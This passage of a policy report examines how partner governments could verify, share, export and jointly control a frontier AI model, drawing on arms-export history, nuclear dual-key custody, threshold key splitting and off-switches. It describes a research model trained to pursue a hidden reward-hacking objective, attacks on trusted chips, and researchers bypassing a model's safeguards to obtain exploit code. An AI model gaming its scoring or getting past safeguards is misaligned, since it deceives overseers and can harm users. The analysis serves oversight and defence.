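| Re-running samples | The developer saves the weights at intervals, and partners repeat some stretches of the training | Works in experiments with small models | Researchers have found ways to forge the records |
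| Trusted chips | A chip signs a statement of which program it ran | Available on some data-centre chips | Whoever has the machine can tamper with it |
| Cryptographic proof | The developer proves that it did the calculation correctly, without revealing the data | Works for very small models | Enormous cost |
| Auditing the model | Testers search the finished model for hidden aims | A few research experiments | Finding nothing doesn't prove that nothing is there |

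**Re-running samples** of the training is a promising way to check pre-training. Suppose a developer divides a run into 10,000 stretches and secretly alters 1% of them. If the partners repeat 300 stretches, chosen at random after the run, they have about a 95% chance of repeating at least one altered stretch, using roughly 3% of the original computation. They then have to recognise the alteration. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so an honest repeat may not match exactly, and a cheating developer could try to hide small changes among the rounding errors.

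If the developer altered 10 of the 10,000 stretches, the same 300 checks would find at least one of them only about 26% of the time. A small amount of further training can change what a model refuses, as Perplexity's version of DeepSeek's R1 showed, so partners should try to repeat or watch all of the training that shapes refusals and use random samples for the rest.

**Trusted chips** would save much of that work, but they are hard to rely on when a partner owns the building that houses them. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. An attacker could also use those keys to fake the evidence that a protected Nvidia chip was running the expected program. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a host government has.

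**Cryptographic proof** doesn't require the partners to trust the host, but it is far from practical. Kaizen, a system presented in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image-recognition model with 10 million weights. A model with a trillion weights is 100,000 times larger. If the time grew only in proportion to size, each step would take nearly three years, and training a frontier model takes many thousands of steps. Better methods could reduce this time a great deal.

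Even perfect proof of which code ran would not have revealed Google's mistake. As far as anyone knows, the chips ran the program correctly. The fault was in the program, which sent the reasoning to the grader, so re-running the training would have reproduced it. These methods can confirm that a developer ran the agreed code, but engineers from the other countries still have to read the code and understand what it rewards.

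The partners can already calculate a hash of the approved weights, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one number. A country with its own copy of the model can use the hash to confirm in minutes that it received the approved version. A country that uses the model through an interface can't do this itself, because it has no access to the weights on the server. It would have to send inspectors to the data centre or rely on trusted chips.

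Auditing could catch some of what the other methods miss. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. For example, the scoring system wrongly favoured recipes that contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams were told that something was wrong with the model and tried to find out what. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective within three days. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, didn't find it.

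Four teams are a small sample, and Anthropic had chosen an objective that left traces in the training data. A government that wanted to hide the model's loyalty to it would presumably be more careful. Still, the result is another reason for partners to demand more access than an interface provides.

A joint programme could run the same kind of exercise on its own staff. Before relying on inspections, the partners could let a small team secretly change several test versions of the model, for example by weakening a refusal or adding a preference for one country's companies. Inspectors from the other countries, given different levels of access, would then try to find the changes. Some versions should be left unaltered, so that inspectors couldn't succeed by reporting a problem every time. If inspectors found nearly all the changes with access to the grading program but few without it, the partners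 would know to insist on that access. If they missed half the changes even with full access, a country that doubted the lead's intentions would have good reason to put its own engineers on the training team or stay out of the programme.

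## Can one partner's export law override the agreement?

One government's licensing office might refuse to let a joint model leave the country even if inspectors found nothing wrong with it and every partner voted to share it. Germany used its technology-release restrictions for years to hold up Eurofighter sales that its partners wanted. In June 2026 the United States used its rules to cut foreign users off from two AI models in a single evening. Other governments could complain and negotiate but couldn't overrule either decision.

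### How American arms-export rules work

The State Department licenses arms exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR. A company needs permission to send a listed weapon abroad and to share technical data about it. Showing a controlled drawing to a French engineer in Texas counts as exporting it to France, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

The foreign buyer also needs American consent to transfer the weapon to a third party or use it in a way it didn't declare. If a European missile contains even one part from the ITAR list, its maker needs American consent to export it, however little the part cost. In 2006 the United States refused to let Spain sell Venezuela 12 military aircraft with American components. The manufacturer looked into replacing the components, but this was too expensive, and the sale collapsed. France had similar trouble in 2018 over a cruise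 missile for Egypt, and its defence minister said the country would try to depend less on American parts.

The Commerce Department runs a second, generally looser system, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), for technology with both civilian and military uses. For most destinations, a foreign product with American parts falls under these rules only if controlled American content exceeds 25% of its value. The US government used the EAR, not ITAR, to restrict AI models in 2026.

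A partner can plan around a refusal at the start of a project, as Japan did when it wrote its own flight-control code for the FS-X. Consent to later transfers is harder to plan for, because the partner has to request it after spending money on the project.

### The exemption for Australia and Britain

Congress authorised an exception for the AUKUS partners in December 2023, and the State Department put it into effect in September 2024. Approved companies and agencies in Australia, Britain and the United States can now exchange most ITAR items without a licence. Australia expected this to remove the licence requirement for more than 70% of the ITAR exports it receives from the United States.

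In return for the exemption, the United States wanted its partners' export controls to be comparable to its own. Australia made it an offence to share some controlled technology with certain foreigners inside Australia without a permit. Removing licence requirements between the three countries therefore depended partly on the other two adopting American-style rules.

It also excludes technologies on a State Department list, including much missile technology and the nuclear propulsion of submarines. Both sender and recipient need approved status. Britain must still ask the United States for permission to pass an American item to a fourth country, such as Japan.

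The exemption did not protect Britain and Australia in June 2026, because the order against Anthropic came from the Commerce Department under different regulations and applied to all foreign nationals. Partners in a joint model would need an exemption from every law the host could use, including laws not yet applied to AI.

### Germany's blocks on Eurofighter sales

Germany makes the Eurofighter's centre fuselage, so no partner can build a jet for export without German parts and the licences to ship them.

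In March 2018 Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum with Britain about buying 48 more Eurofighters. That October, Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and Germany stopped approving arms exports to the kingdom. Britain's foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, protested to his German counterpart without success. Germany dropped its opposition to the sale in January 2024. Its foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, explained that Saudi Arabia was helping to protect Israel by shooting down Houthi missiles. By November 2025, when President Trump said he would sell the Saudis F-35s, they still hadn't ordered the extra Eurofighters.

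Turkey announced in November 2023 that it wanted 40 of the jets. Britain and Spain supported the sale, but Germany refused to approve it. German newspapers reported another refusal in April 2025, after Turkish authorities jailed Istanbul's mayor, the president's main rival. Germany's new government agreed to the sale that July. In October, Turkey ordered 20 jets from Britain for about £8 billion.

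No court or arbitrator ended either block. Germany changed its view of Saudi Arabia after the war in Gaza began, and it had a new chancellor by the time it approved the Turkish sale. A German voter could fairly argue that the system worked, since a country that objects to a war shouldn't have to supply it. But the delay also hurt the partners, who had no way to shorten it.

Germany's refusals blocked exports of new aircraft but did not affect its partners' own fleets. A German veto over a joint model would likewise have little effect on partners that already had the weights. But if the model ran only on servers in Germany, the German government could cut off all users within hours.

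### Promises not to block exports

France and Germany had tried to prevent such disputes half a century earlier. Under the Debré–Schmidt agreement of 1971–72, named after their defence ministers, neither country would stop the other from exporting weapons they had developed together. Either could withhold its components only in exceptional cases and after consulting the other. Both countries exported the jointly built Alpha Jet and Milan missile widely. But the agreement depended on political goodwill and lost much of its force as German export policy became stricter.

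They replaced it with a binding agreement in 2019, which Spain and Britain later joined. The text published by the UK government requires partners in a joint programme to tell each other about possible sales "well in advance of the start of formal negotiations". According to Hogan Lovells' *UK's accession to the Agreement on Defence Export Controls*, a partner may oppose a sale only in exceptional situations, such as when the sale compromises its direct interests. Germany could presumably have said that the Saudi and Turkish sales did so. Neither dispute tested the rule, because Britain was outside the agreement for most or all of that time.

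The 2019 agreement also exempts small component shares in systems that the countries did not develop together. If German parts make up less than 20% of the value of a French system, Germany must license them without reassessing the buyer, unless they are on a list of excluded items. Britain introduced an open licence for exports under this rule in September 2026, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2026/19* (2026).

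A value threshold would work badly for a model. Post-training cost very little for GPT-3, so a country that did only that work might contribute far less than 20% of the cost and lose its say over who received the model. The supplier of the chips might account for more than half. Partners would do better to list the contributions that carry a right to object, such as grading instructions or sensitive data, than to add up their costs.

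The treaty behind GCAP, the British, Italian and Japanese fighter, contains a weaker commitment. Article 5, in the English text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, requires the three countries to support transfers of items and information among themselves "to the maximum extent possible", but "in accordance with legal obligations and regulations" and with due regard for national security. The ministry's Japanese summary, *GIGO設立条約*, describes a similar duty to support one another's export plans, with similar conditions. A government that refused a transfer because its own law prohibited it could therefore say it had kept to the treaty.

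Japan is developing a fighter with Britain and Italy, but its rules didn't allow it to export the finished aircraft to other countries. This worried its partners because exports would spread the cost. In March 2024 the Japanese cabinet relaxed the rules for this aircraft, but only for buyers that have defence agreements with Japan and aren't at war, and it kept the right to decide each case.

### The orders of June 2026

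Anthropic's Project Glasswing had been letting selected organisations use Mythos to find flaws in their own software. About 50 had access from April. On June 2 the company announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would admit about 150 more from over 15 countries, once they met its security requirements. They included organisations in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which relied on the Financial Times.

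Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported the day before that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would be the first EU body to join. The US government already had some influence over this access. DigitalToday reported that Anthropic had told the EU it needed government approval to provide the model.

A week later Anthropic released two models with the same weights. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners, while anyone could use Fable 5. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign, so it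 disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, presumably including the preview version of Mythos that the first partners were using.

The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote in a letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A report from Amazon prompted the letter. Amazon's researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw.

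There are conflicting accounts of the warning Anthropic received. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government had asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing before then about a threat to national security (*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

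Anthropic later tested the report's findings on other models and found that all of them, including several older and weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. The company stood to benefit from this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked Lutnick to lift the order.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations also let the Commerce Department inform a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that officials have often sent these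 "is informed" letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Nobody had previously used one to restrict a product worldwide. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order also covered transferring a model between foreign countries or within one.

Using a model over the internet probably doesn't count as an export. Mayer Brown cites Commerce Department opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treat remote use of software as a service that export rules don't cover, as long as the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

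Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds weak the argument that access to a model is an export because users could extract its abilities by training another model on its answers. It notes that the EAR's deemed-export rule doesn't cover compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By contrast, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls a model's weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself.

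No court settled the question. A customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23 but dropped the case when access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Four members of Congress had asked Lutnick what evidence he had, who would decide whether to restore access, and by what criteria (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

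On June 26, Commerce Secretary Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. The permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure, so foreign partners were still waiting for access.

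The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI explained that the government had requested this and that it agreed because this seemed the quickest route to a full release. It added that such a process shouldn't become the default, partly because it keeps the best tools from "global partners who need them". Officials approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). So the government could hold back a model without a formal order.

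Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic on June 30, after 18 days. Both models returned on July 1, but Mythos 5 was still limited to approved organisations. OpenAI got permission to launch GPT-5.6 publicly on July 9, as Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reported.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also promised US agencies earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

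An order about exports therefore led to a stricter safety setting for users everywhere and gave one government a larger role in evaluation. A programmer in Helsinki got the new filter, though the Finnish government had no say in it. In a joint programme, a host could use its export law the same way to get changes it had failed to win by vote.

ENISA received Mythos 5 only in September. The Commission confirmed this on September 10, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That was 72 days after the controls ended and 100 days after Glasswing's expansion. The order probably doesn't explain the whole delay, because the two sides also had to agree on how ENISA would secure its access, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. OpenAI gave the agency GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

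### Applying such an order to a joint model

Owning a share of a model wouldn't exempt a partner from the host's export law, which applies to technology and people wherever the host claims jurisdiction over them. If the weights were in Virginia, a Dutch ministry that had paid a tenth of the cost would still be a foreign recipient under US law. How much the host could stop with an export order would depend on what it had on its territory.

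| What the host has | What its order could stop | What the other partners could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The only data centre with the weights | All use by the other partners, and their engineers' work on the model | Very little until the host relents |
| The post-training team, while partners hold copies | New versions, fixes and advice | Run and retrain the copies they have |
| The company that supplies the chips | New chips, and perhaps repairs | Use the chips already installed |
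| Only some citizens who work for the project abroad | Possibly those people's work | Replace them, if anyone else has the skills |

The same order would disrupt staffing more at a joint laboratory than it did at Anthropic, which lost the help of its foreign employees on two models for two weeks. The host country might count most of a joint laboratory's staff as foreigners, so the order could stop training as well as distribution. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

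A partner's law can also apply to its citizens abroad. In October 2022 the United States restricted what Americans could do for advanced chip factories in China. ASML, a Dutch company, told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it worked out what the rules meant. A partner government could likewise tell its citizens to stop working on a jointly trained model in Paris.

It's less clear whether American controls would apply to a model because Europeans had trained it on American chips. A finished model doesn't contain the chips the way a missile contains its parts. But the Biden administration published a rule in January 2025 that came close to extending control on this basis. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those trained abroad on advanced chips subject to American controls. Companies based in the United States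 and 18 favoured countries and territories would have had much more freedom to share weights. Five of EFAI's seven founding states were on that list, but Poland and Luxembourg were not. The Trump administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply, though a later administration could bring it back.

Europe's own export laws would restrict EFAI less. Firms can send most dual-use technology from one EU country to another without a licence. But if Britain or Japan joined, sending them the weights would count as an export from the EU, and any member state could impose its own export controls on security grounds.

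The host could reasonably keep some power to intervene. If Amazon had found that Fable would help anyone attack a power grid, few partners would have wanted to wait for a vote. Anthropic itself thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair legal process. But these reasons support a safety rule for every user better than a rule based on nationality, because a dangerous model is dangerous whoever uses it. An export order is better suited to preventing a hostile state from getting the technology, and partners could address most of that risk by agreeing on security standards and a list of barred users.

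### Exemptions, siting and duplicate copies

A treaty exemption would help most against routine licensing. Partners could agree that weights, training code and grading instructions can move freely between named sites and named staff of any partner nationality. Each legislature would have to write this into its own export law, because licensing officials must apply the statute even if a minister has promised otherwise. The exemption still might not last, because under American law Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute. Britain and Australia signed treaties with the United States in 2007 that were supposed to remove the need for many arms-export licences, but companies made little use of them because of the exclusions and paperwork.

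States are unlikely to give up their national security exceptions altogether. They might accept limits on how they use them, such as a duty to give reasons, a right for partners to see the evidence, and an expiry date for each order unless the joint board renews it. But a two-week limit would have shortened the June order by only four days, which would do little to help a hospital or an air force that depends on the model. For essential uses, it matters more that the existing service continues while the governments argue.

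The location of the main data centre decides which government can stop the model most quickly. Partners could put the data centre in a country whose law allows transfers to all of them, and choose operators that don't answer to another government. They could also give control of the site to a joint organisation with international legal personality, like GCAP's. A host country will usually agree not to enter such an organisation's premises or seize its archives. Treating the weights as archives might prevent the host from taking them, but nobody has tried this with a frontier model. It also wouldn't protect a contractor that supplied the servers and had to obey its own government.

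Moving the site out of the United States might leave the partners without American money and computing power, which would be a serious loss if they can't replace them. The move also wouldn't remove the problem, because the project would then be subject to another host country's export law. Germany's record with the Eurofighter is a reason to consider a country's export politics as well as its alliances.

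Keeping copies of the model in different countries would give the strongest protection against a sudden cut-off. Suppose each host country had a 5% chance of ordering a cut-off in a given year, independently of the others. A partnership with one site would face a 5% risk of losing access to every copy, while one with two sites would face a 0.25% risk. But if each site also had a 2% annual chance of theft, as in the earlier illustration, a second site would raise the chance of at least one theft to about 4%. A third would raise it to nearly 6% and reduce the risk of a total cut-off by less than a quarter of a percentage point. On these invented numbers, two sites look better than three, and even the second may not be worth adding, because a theft is permanent while the June order lasted 18 days.

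The partners would have to deliver the second copy before a dispute began. Export law covers a model's weights more clearly than its other parts, so a host would have its strongest legal case when refusing to send them. Once the weights were in Finland, the host could still claim authority over them, as the United States did over transfers between and within foreign countries, but it would need Finnish cooperation to enforce the claim. Each new version would give the host another chance to refuse. An agreement could require delivery to the second site before anyone uses a new version, so that a host that blocked delivery would also delay its own use.

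Partners could retaliate with their own export laws. Winter-Levy and two co-authors recommend that countries find such leverage in the AI supply chain, because it would be useful in almost every future they consider. The Dutch government, for example, already requires licences for exports of some of ASML's chipmaking machines. But a chip factory can run for months or years without new machines, whereas Fable's users lost access to the model the same day. The threat of retaliation might deter a host from starting a long dispute, but it would do little for a ministry that needed the model back within days.

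### Asking the licensing offices first

A court ruling on whether remote use is an export would settle part of the question under US law, as would a law like the one the House passed in January. Either would matter most to partners that planned to use a joint model over the internet. Partners that wanted their own copies of the model could assume that a host's export law applied to the weights.

Governments could learn much of the answer before they sign. Each could ask its own licensing office for a written ruling on the draft agreement, covering which files need a licence, which foreign staff may see them, and who can suspend a transfer. The partners could then send the weights of a small, harmless model in both directions between every pair of countries, applying for the same licences as they would for the real one. Seven countries would make 42 shipments. If 40 arrived within a week and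 the two that failed were both sent from the same country, that country would be a poor place for the only data centre.

According to a person close to Anthropic quoted by Reuters, the US government had tested Fable with the company and approved its release days before ordering it withdrawn. The next such order will therefore show more than any drill in calm conditions about how a government acts in a crisis, particularly if that government has signed an exemption for its partners. If it restricted everyone else's access but left its partners' alone, the exemption would be worth negotiating. If it cut them off too, partners would have good reason to insist on a copy of the model in their own countries.

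## Can a veto on deployment be enforced?

The government running the model could ignore a deployment veto that rests only on a promise, and its partners could only protest. If the partners have physical control, the model won't run until they act, for example by supplying part of a key. Britain has had both kinds of veto over American nuclear weapons. The promised veto lasted less than five years, while the physical one lasted as long as the missiles it covered.

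### The Quebec Agreement

Britain's atomic bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys, began serious work before the American one did. In July 1942 the minister in charge warned Winston Churchill that this lead was "a dwindling asset". The Americans soon overtook the British and stopped sharing most of what they learned. Churchill and President Roosevelt restored cooperation in Quebec in August 1943.

The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, committed the United States and Britain never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent". Only the United States would have bombs soon, so the consent clause was in practice a British veto. Neither country could pass information to a third without the other's agreement, and a committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. In return, Churchill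 let the president decide what commercial benefit Britain would get from atomic energy after the war.

The clause was applied once. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records that on July 4, 1945, twelve days before the first test explosion, a British field marshal told the committee that his government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. The Americans evidently took the clause seriously enough to get a formal answer. Nobody knows what they would have done if Britain had refused.

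Roosevelt had kept the agreement secret from Congress, which passed a law in 1946 that ended most sharing of atomic information with other countries. A congressional committee learned of the veto only in May 1947, and its members were furious. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* describes a meeting that November at which a State Department official, Robert Lovett, told two senators that he aimed to scrap the clause. Lovett explained that Britain had wanted it partly because an American atomic attack in Europe could bring reprisals against British cities. One of the senators, Arthur Vandenberg, said he would seek conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the negotiations failed.

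They succeeded on January 7, 1948. Two weeks later, in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), Lovett assured Congress that "all embarrassing political provisions" were gone. The new arrangement was a committee minute, so the Senate did not have to approve it. Britain also agreed to give up most of its uranium stockpile, although its negotiators had arrived with orders not to ship any. It got an exchange of information in nine areas, but because of the 1946 law, the United States shared less than Britain wanted, according to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*.

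Britain tried to recover some influence in December 1950, when press reports suggested that President Truman might use the atomic bomb in the Korean War. Truman told the prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he would not consider using it without consulting Britain. Attlee asked for this in writing, but Truman refused, saying that writing down a man's word did not make it any better. Jessup and Arneson's *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* records that American officials left the promise out of the public statement and urged the British to delete it from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they sent to Washington but kept it in their own.

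The written clause had some force, since American officials negotiated an end to it instead of ignoring it. But Britain could not stop an American bomber, and by 1947 it badly needed American money. Partners in a joint model could avoid one mistake of that agreement by having every legislature publicly approve the veto and requiring the same approval to remove it. The same safeguard would have made it harder to end the British clause through an official minute, though it would not have stopped Vandenberg from threatening Britain's aid.

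### Two keys for one missile

Between 1958 and 1963, the Royal Air Force operated a force of American-built Thor missiles in Britain that eventually numbered 60, all under dual-key control, according to Nautilus Institute's *United Kingdom Nuclear Weapon Command Control and Communications*. American law barred the United States from handing over the warheads. If the warheads had all been stored at one base, getting the missiles ready could have taken up to 57 hours, so the two countries kept the warheads at the missile sites and each held a key.

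The missile could not launch without an RAF officer's key. An American officer's key armed the warhead, and without it the missile could fly only unarmed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American detachment kept custody of the warheads and handled the release orders from Washington. With both keys, the crew could launch in about 15 minutes. So requiring two governments' consent need not be slow, as long as both have officers at the site and have decided in advance who can give the order.

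The British key covered only those 60 missiles. An American president could still have attacked the Soviet Union with other weapons, and Britain had bombs of its own. The keys also depended on the people guarding them. Few Americans were at the sites, so British troops could presumably have overpowered them, though this would have badly damaged the alliance.

The arrangement came under pressure in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the RAF brought 59 of the Thor missiles to readiness. The historians Twigg and Scott (2000) found that Prime Minister Harold Macmillan was inclined to use the Thors in diplomacy to avoid escalation, though they played no diplomatic role in the end. Neither government tried to launch without the other, but this is only weak evidence that the keys worked, because neither wanted to launch at all.

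Britain paid for physical control of its Thor missiles. In Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament, a minister explained that Britain had owned and manned them and had paid for nearly everything except the American custodians. A member of the House of Lords had asked what it would cost to have a British "finger on the safety catch" of the American cruise missiles due to arrive that year. The minister answered with the cost of providing 160 missiles, which suggests that the government thought it would have to buy the missiles to get physical control. Britain accepted them without that control and relied on an understanding that any use would be a joint decision.

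### Splitting a key among the partners

Under threshold custody, the partners encrypt the model's weights and split the key so that a set number of them must act together to recover it. This gives them roughly the same joint control over the weights that the Thor keys gave over a warhead. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key in 1979.

Suppose three partners want any two of them to be able to recover a secret number, 5. They choose a random slope, here 3, and draw a line that starts at the secret:

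f(x) = 5 + 3x (modulo 17)

"Modulo 17" means counting around a clock with 17 positions numbered 0 to 16, so that 17 becomes 0 and 20 becomes 3. Each partner gets one point on the line:

| Partner | Calculation | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 + 3 × 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 + 3 × 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 5 + 3 × 3 | 14 |

If partners 1 and 3 combine their shares, they see that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step. Going back one step from partner 1's share gives the secret, 8 − 3 = 5. The other two pairs get the same answer.

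From its own share, Partner 1 knows only that the line passes through 8 at the first step. That fits a secret of 0 with a slope of 8, but also a secret of 12 with a slope of 13, because 12 + 13 = 25, which is 8 on this clock. Exactly one slope fits each of the 17 possible secrets, so a single share doesn't help identify the secret.

Forethought's proposal to let any six of nine founders unlock the weights needs a curve instead of a line:

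f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The secret is s, and the five a's are random. Six points determine the curve, while five leave every possible secret equally likely. In practice s would be an encryption key with about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and the calculation would use a prime larger than that instead of 17. Each founder's share would be about 32 bytes, however large the model was. Any of the 84 possible groups of six founders could unlock the model, and any four founders could keep it locked by withholding their shares.

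The threshold also protects against accidents. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to rerun an election because one of its three trustees had lost a key and the system needed all three. The association then changed the rule to require only two of the three trustees. If each of nine founders were unreachable or unwilling 10% of the time, independently, a rule requiring all nine would unlock the model 39% of the time, compared with 99% for a rule requiring six.

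A plain six-of-nine split doesn't match Forethought's voting rules, under which the United States can block any major decision. Six smaller founders could combine their shares and unlock the weights without the United States. The project could match the voting rules by making two keys and requiring both. It would give one to the United States and split the other so that any five of the eight remaining founders could recover it. Unlocking the weights would then require the United States and five other founders. The project would have to keep a backup of the American key, because losing that key would lock everyone out.

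### Where the weights are unlocked

A chip normally has to decrypt a model's weights into its memory to answer a request. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for a frontier model. So once six founders have unlocked the model, whoever controls the machine might copy the key or the weights, and would then never need the founders' consent again. Thor's American officers did not have this problem, because arming one warhead did not let the RAF arm others without them.

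The host has the weights in usable form during training and testing, before anyone votes on release. If the partners only encrypt the finished model, they have to trust that the host didn't keep an unencrypted copy. To avoid relying on that trust, they need control over the machines from the start of the training run.

Protected hardware, meaning the trusted chips that could also help to verify training, could close much of this gap. Such a chip keeps part of its memory encrypted, so that the owner of the machine can't read it. Unlocking would work like this:

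1. The host loads the encrypted weights onto protected chips.
2. The chips sign a statement of the program they are running.
3. Each founder's own server checks that this is the approved program. If the founder's government agrees to the use, the server sends its share of the key through an encrypted connection.
4. After six shares arrive, the chips reconstruct the key and decrypt the weights inside protected memory.
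5. The chips erase the key when they restart or when the permission expires, and the founders have to agree again.

With this arrangement, the founders could control continued use as well as first release, but only if the chips' owners cannot extract secrets from them.

### Protected hardware in 2025 and 2026

The H100 was Nvidia's first AI chip with this kind of protection. A model with a trillion weights needs dozens of chips, so the connections between them need protecting too. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin system would extend the protection across a rack of 72 chips. Nvidia markets the protection mainly to reassure customers that a cloud company's staff and software can't read their data.

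A government with tools and plenty of time alone with the machines is much harder to defend against, as the TEE.fail attack showed. Also in autumn 2025, European researchers showed that a device costing about $50, which they called Battering RAM, could defeat protections on Intel and AMD servers when placed between a processor and its memory. Both companies consider such physical attacks outside what their products are designed to resist. That limit is reasonable for a bank renting servers from a reputable company, but a joint programme would be relying on the chips to withstand attacks by their owner.

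Better designs exist only as proposals. In 2025 James Petrie and co-authors proposed sealing AI chips in a case with a small security processor, which would check each job against agreed rules and disable the chip if anyone opened the case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also calls for tamper-resistant controls on chips, but assumes that governments would first have to develop them. Its draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would halt work towards AI that greatly surpasses people. Until the controls were ready, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

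A joint programme could borrow that stopgap, which resembles the posting of American officers at the Thor sites. Staff from several partner countries would live near the data centre, check the machines for tampering, and keep some of the key shares in a device that erases them if anyone forces it open. If the host's troops arrived, the foreign staff could restart the machines and leave the host with encrypted files. This would probably deter a sudden seizure, but it would do little about a copy that the host's engineers had already made in secret.

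### Shared off-switches

Forethought proposes off-switches in data centres to stop the United States from taking over the project. Its draft treaty includes neither the switches nor the encryption, and Forethought proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible". Many of the switches would be in buildings that American forces could enter, so the partners would need to find out quickly if anyone had disconnected them.

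A switch could cut the power, disconnect the network or erase the key. Cutting the power is simple, but the host can turn it back on. Erasing the key is better because the machines can't restart the model until six founders send their shares of the key again. None of these would affect copies on computers the switch doesn't reach, including any national copies.

Turning off a model that runs in one company's data centres is not technically hard. Anthropic disabled two models for every customer in a single evening in June 2026. Several governments sharing control of the switch would be new, and apparently none have announced such an arrangement. The chip industry has resisted a related idea. In August 2025, after American legislators proposed location checks for exported chips and Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about hidden controls, Nvidia's chief security officer argued against putting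 kill switches in chips because hackers could exploit them. A switch for one guarded data centre would be a smaller target than one in every chip, but it would still attract an enemy who wanted to disable the partners' systems.

The partners would also have to decide how many of them it takes to stop the model. Suppose each of nine founders has a 5% chance in a given year of wanting to stop it for a bad reason, and a 60% chance of recognising a real danger in time, all independently:

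| Founders needed to stop the model | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Chance of stopping a real danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 7% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 90% |
| 6 | About one in a million | 48% |

On these invented figures, requiring two founders to stop the model looks much better than letting any one of them stop it alone, and requiring six is close to having no off switch in an emergency. Real founders' judgments would be correlated, which would narrow the differences between the rows. Stopping the model should still require far fewer founders than starting it.

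### Release, new uses and continued use

A veto can apply to a model's first release, to each new use, or to uses that have already begun. If the partners can't agree, the consequences are different:

| Veto on | If the partners deadlock | How well they could enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First release | The model stays locked | Fairly well, if their control began during training |
| Each new use | Existing uses continue and the new one waits | Poorly, unless the use needs a separate key or server |
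| Continued use, through an off-switch | The model keeps running | Well for machines connected to the switch |
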